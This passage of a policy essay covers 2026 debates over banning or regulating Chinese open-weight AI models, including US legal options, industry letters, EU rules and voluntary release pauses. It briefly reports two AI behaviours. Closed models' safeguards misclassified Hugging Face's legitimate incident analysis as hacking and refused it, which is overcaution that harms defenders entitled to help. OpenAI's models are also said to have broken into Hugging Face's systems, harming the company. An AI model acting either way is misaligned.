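Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July revived an argument in Washington about banning Chinese open models. Officials had considered several ways to do this in 2025, but colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked them all, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Some of the opponents had since left. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists further options from that July. They differ in whom officials would have had to watch:

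| Option | Effect | Whom officials would watch |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Americans need a licence to supply the listed laboratories | Companies that deal with those laboratories |
| Liability for hosts | Companies that host Chinese models pay for security breaches | Cloud and hosting companies |
| Supply-chain rules or emergency powers | Businesses may not use the models | Potentially every business |
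| Ban on government use | Agencies may not use the models | Agencies and their suppliers |
| Official warning | Businesses learn of the risks and decide for themselves | Nobody |

The Entity List is an odd way to limit access to foreign AI models, because it restricts what Americans send to a foreign company, while the worry was about what they download from one. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

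Officials justified action mainly by accusing Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. Moonshot denied it, and Lambert thought Fable 5 was unlikely to have mattered because Anthropic had released it only five weeks before Kimi K3. Just Security argues that companies should take complaints about stolen intellectual property to the US International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing products out of the country. That seems a better way to settle a disputed accusation than a national security order, which can take effect before anyone has tested the evidence.

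Another legal problem for a ban under emergency powers is that the main statute exempts "informational materials". In 2020, federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok partly for that reason. Weights might also count as speech. American courts have held that source code can be protected speech, but people write source code, whereas a training process produces weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled but argues that, even so, any licensing system should include free-speech protections. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open weights.

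Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* pointed out that an outright ban might be nearly impossible to enforce because companies can keep the weights on their own machines. Officials could order websites and cloud companies to stop offering a model, and most large businesses would obey. To find the remaining copies, officials would have to search private computers or monitor internet traffic. A strict ban on models people have already downloaded is therefore the policy in this debate that comes closest to the surveillance Suleyman fears.

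### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July, Microsoft, Suleyman's employer, and other technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open weights. It had 77 signatories at first, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They don't mention China, although the models at risk of restriction were Chinese.

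Hugging Face had just given supporters of open models a good example. When OpenAI's models broke into its systems that month, the company first tried to use closed American models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards misclassified the work as hacking. It then ran the open GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Uren reports that the model helped it go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This doesn't prove that open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Developers of closed models could also solve the problem by giving trusted defenders versions with fewer safeguards.

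Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company post that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wants tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubts that wide access favours defenders, especially in biology.

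Just Security suspects that Anthropic is trying to get rid of its Chinese competitors indirectly, since a crackdown on distillation could become a reason to ban their models. That worry is reasonable for distillation but not for testing, which would apply to Anthropic's models too. The bigger problem with Amodei's plan is that testing would have to be global to be effective, as he admits. A test required only of American laboratories would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3's weights later that day.

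### What Washington did instead

According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House settled for a framework that lets companies volunteer closed models for review but leaves open models alone, with no restrictions after their release. This gets the risks backwards, because open release is irreversible and so needs the most careful review beforehand.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile acted against distillation by making its models' reasoning harder to extract, looking for customers who seemed to be copying the models in bulk, and closing tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic estimates that these steps cut the reasoning text available for copying by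 90% to 99%. It says it wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate activity, but on a service this large that could still inconvenience many people. Anthropic's approach is one of the few restrictions that depend on monitoring users, though only its own.

In November the government returned to chip controls with a new rule that restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres abroad, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Chip exporters and data centres must find out whether anyone in an embargoed country, such as China, owns or controls their customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences, because buyers there might pass the chips on. The rule is consistent with Khawam's view that export controls can reduce the risks of open models only if they target the right choke points.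 It may make the next Kimi model harder to train, but it does not affect Kimi K3.

### China, Europe and Congress

Beijing may also restrict open models. In July, Uren cited reports that Beijing was considering export limits on new ones, and he expects the government to become less comfortable with free release as the models get better at hacking. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3's weights in August. China could build new restrictions on its existing system, in which the internet regulator screens every model before a developer may offer it to the public there. The regulator mainly enforces censorship. If it also tested for weapons knowledge, the world would be safer from Chinese open models, but the same officials would still be suppressing political speech.

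The European Union's AI Act applies to both open and closed models, but it exempts developers of open models from some paperwork. They lose this exemption if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can demand that they withdraw a model from the market. Enforcing these rules involves monitoring companies rather than citizens. However, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were both trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the Commission would have to use other criteria to classify models like these as posing systemic risk.

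The US Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. A law like this would at least replace private letters with published procedures, as Anthropic requested in June.

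Other bills deal only with what the government uses. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would keep the Defense Department from using models by ten Chinese developers, or models substantially derived from theirs. These bans would be fairly easy to enforce, because suppliers have to tell the government what they are selling. They could also persuade many contractors to avoid Chinese models altogether. The bans would protect government computers, but criminals could still use Chinese models against the public.

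### Voluntary restraint

The strictest limits at the end of 2026 are those companies set for themselves. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The pause on releases could matter more, because it keeps new abilities away from attackers and anyone who wants to distil them.

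The pause doesn't require surveillance of anyone outside Anthropic, but no outsider can enforce it. Anthropic can end it at any time, and will lose customers if its competitors keep releasing models. Its staff can also keep using models that nobody else has. Davidson and colleagues worry about this kind of exclusive access, so a long pause would need outside oversight.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI went further and withheld the details of a discovery. They announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms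 new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery.

The two companies faced much the same problem as Szilard in Bostrom's story of the easy bomb. Their warning left out the algorithms and so gave few clues. But two laboratories found the weaknesses independently, so a third probably could too. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the announcement. Open models are presumably further behind unreleased models than behind released ones, which may give everyone else some extra time. However, banks and hospitals often take years to replace old systems.

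### How much surveillance control has taken

| Attempt | Who had to be watched | How long it lasted | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI's staff and partners | 9 months | Time for research, though others copied the model |
| First Llama models | Researchers with access | About a week | Very little |
| 2025 rule on weights | Exporters of closed models | Never enforced | Nothing |
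| June 2026 order | Nobody, once the models were off | 18 days | A new filter and promises to the government |
| Anthropic's pause on releases | Anthropic's staff | Since November 2026 | Too early to tell |
| Cryptography methods | Staff of two companies | Since December 2026 | Time for defenders |

A company that has the only copies of a model can restrict access without broad surveillance, but such restrictions have been indiscriminate. OpenAI kept GPT-2 from honest researchers as well as spammers, and Anthropic had to cut off Americans to cut off foreigners. A government that wants to stop only dangerous users has to find out who the users are, and the more selective it tries to be, the more it has to monitor them. Blunt restrictions are better for privacy, but they become harder to justify as more hospitals and businesses depend on the models.

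Voluntary restraint also depends on how few companies have dangerous models. Suppose each such company has a 90% chance of keeping its model closed for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is 81% with two companies but about 35% with ten, and a single release is enough to make a dangerous model available to everyone. Voluntary restraint can delay the spread of dangerous models while only a handful of companies can build them, but it is unlikely to last once ten companies in several countries have caught up.
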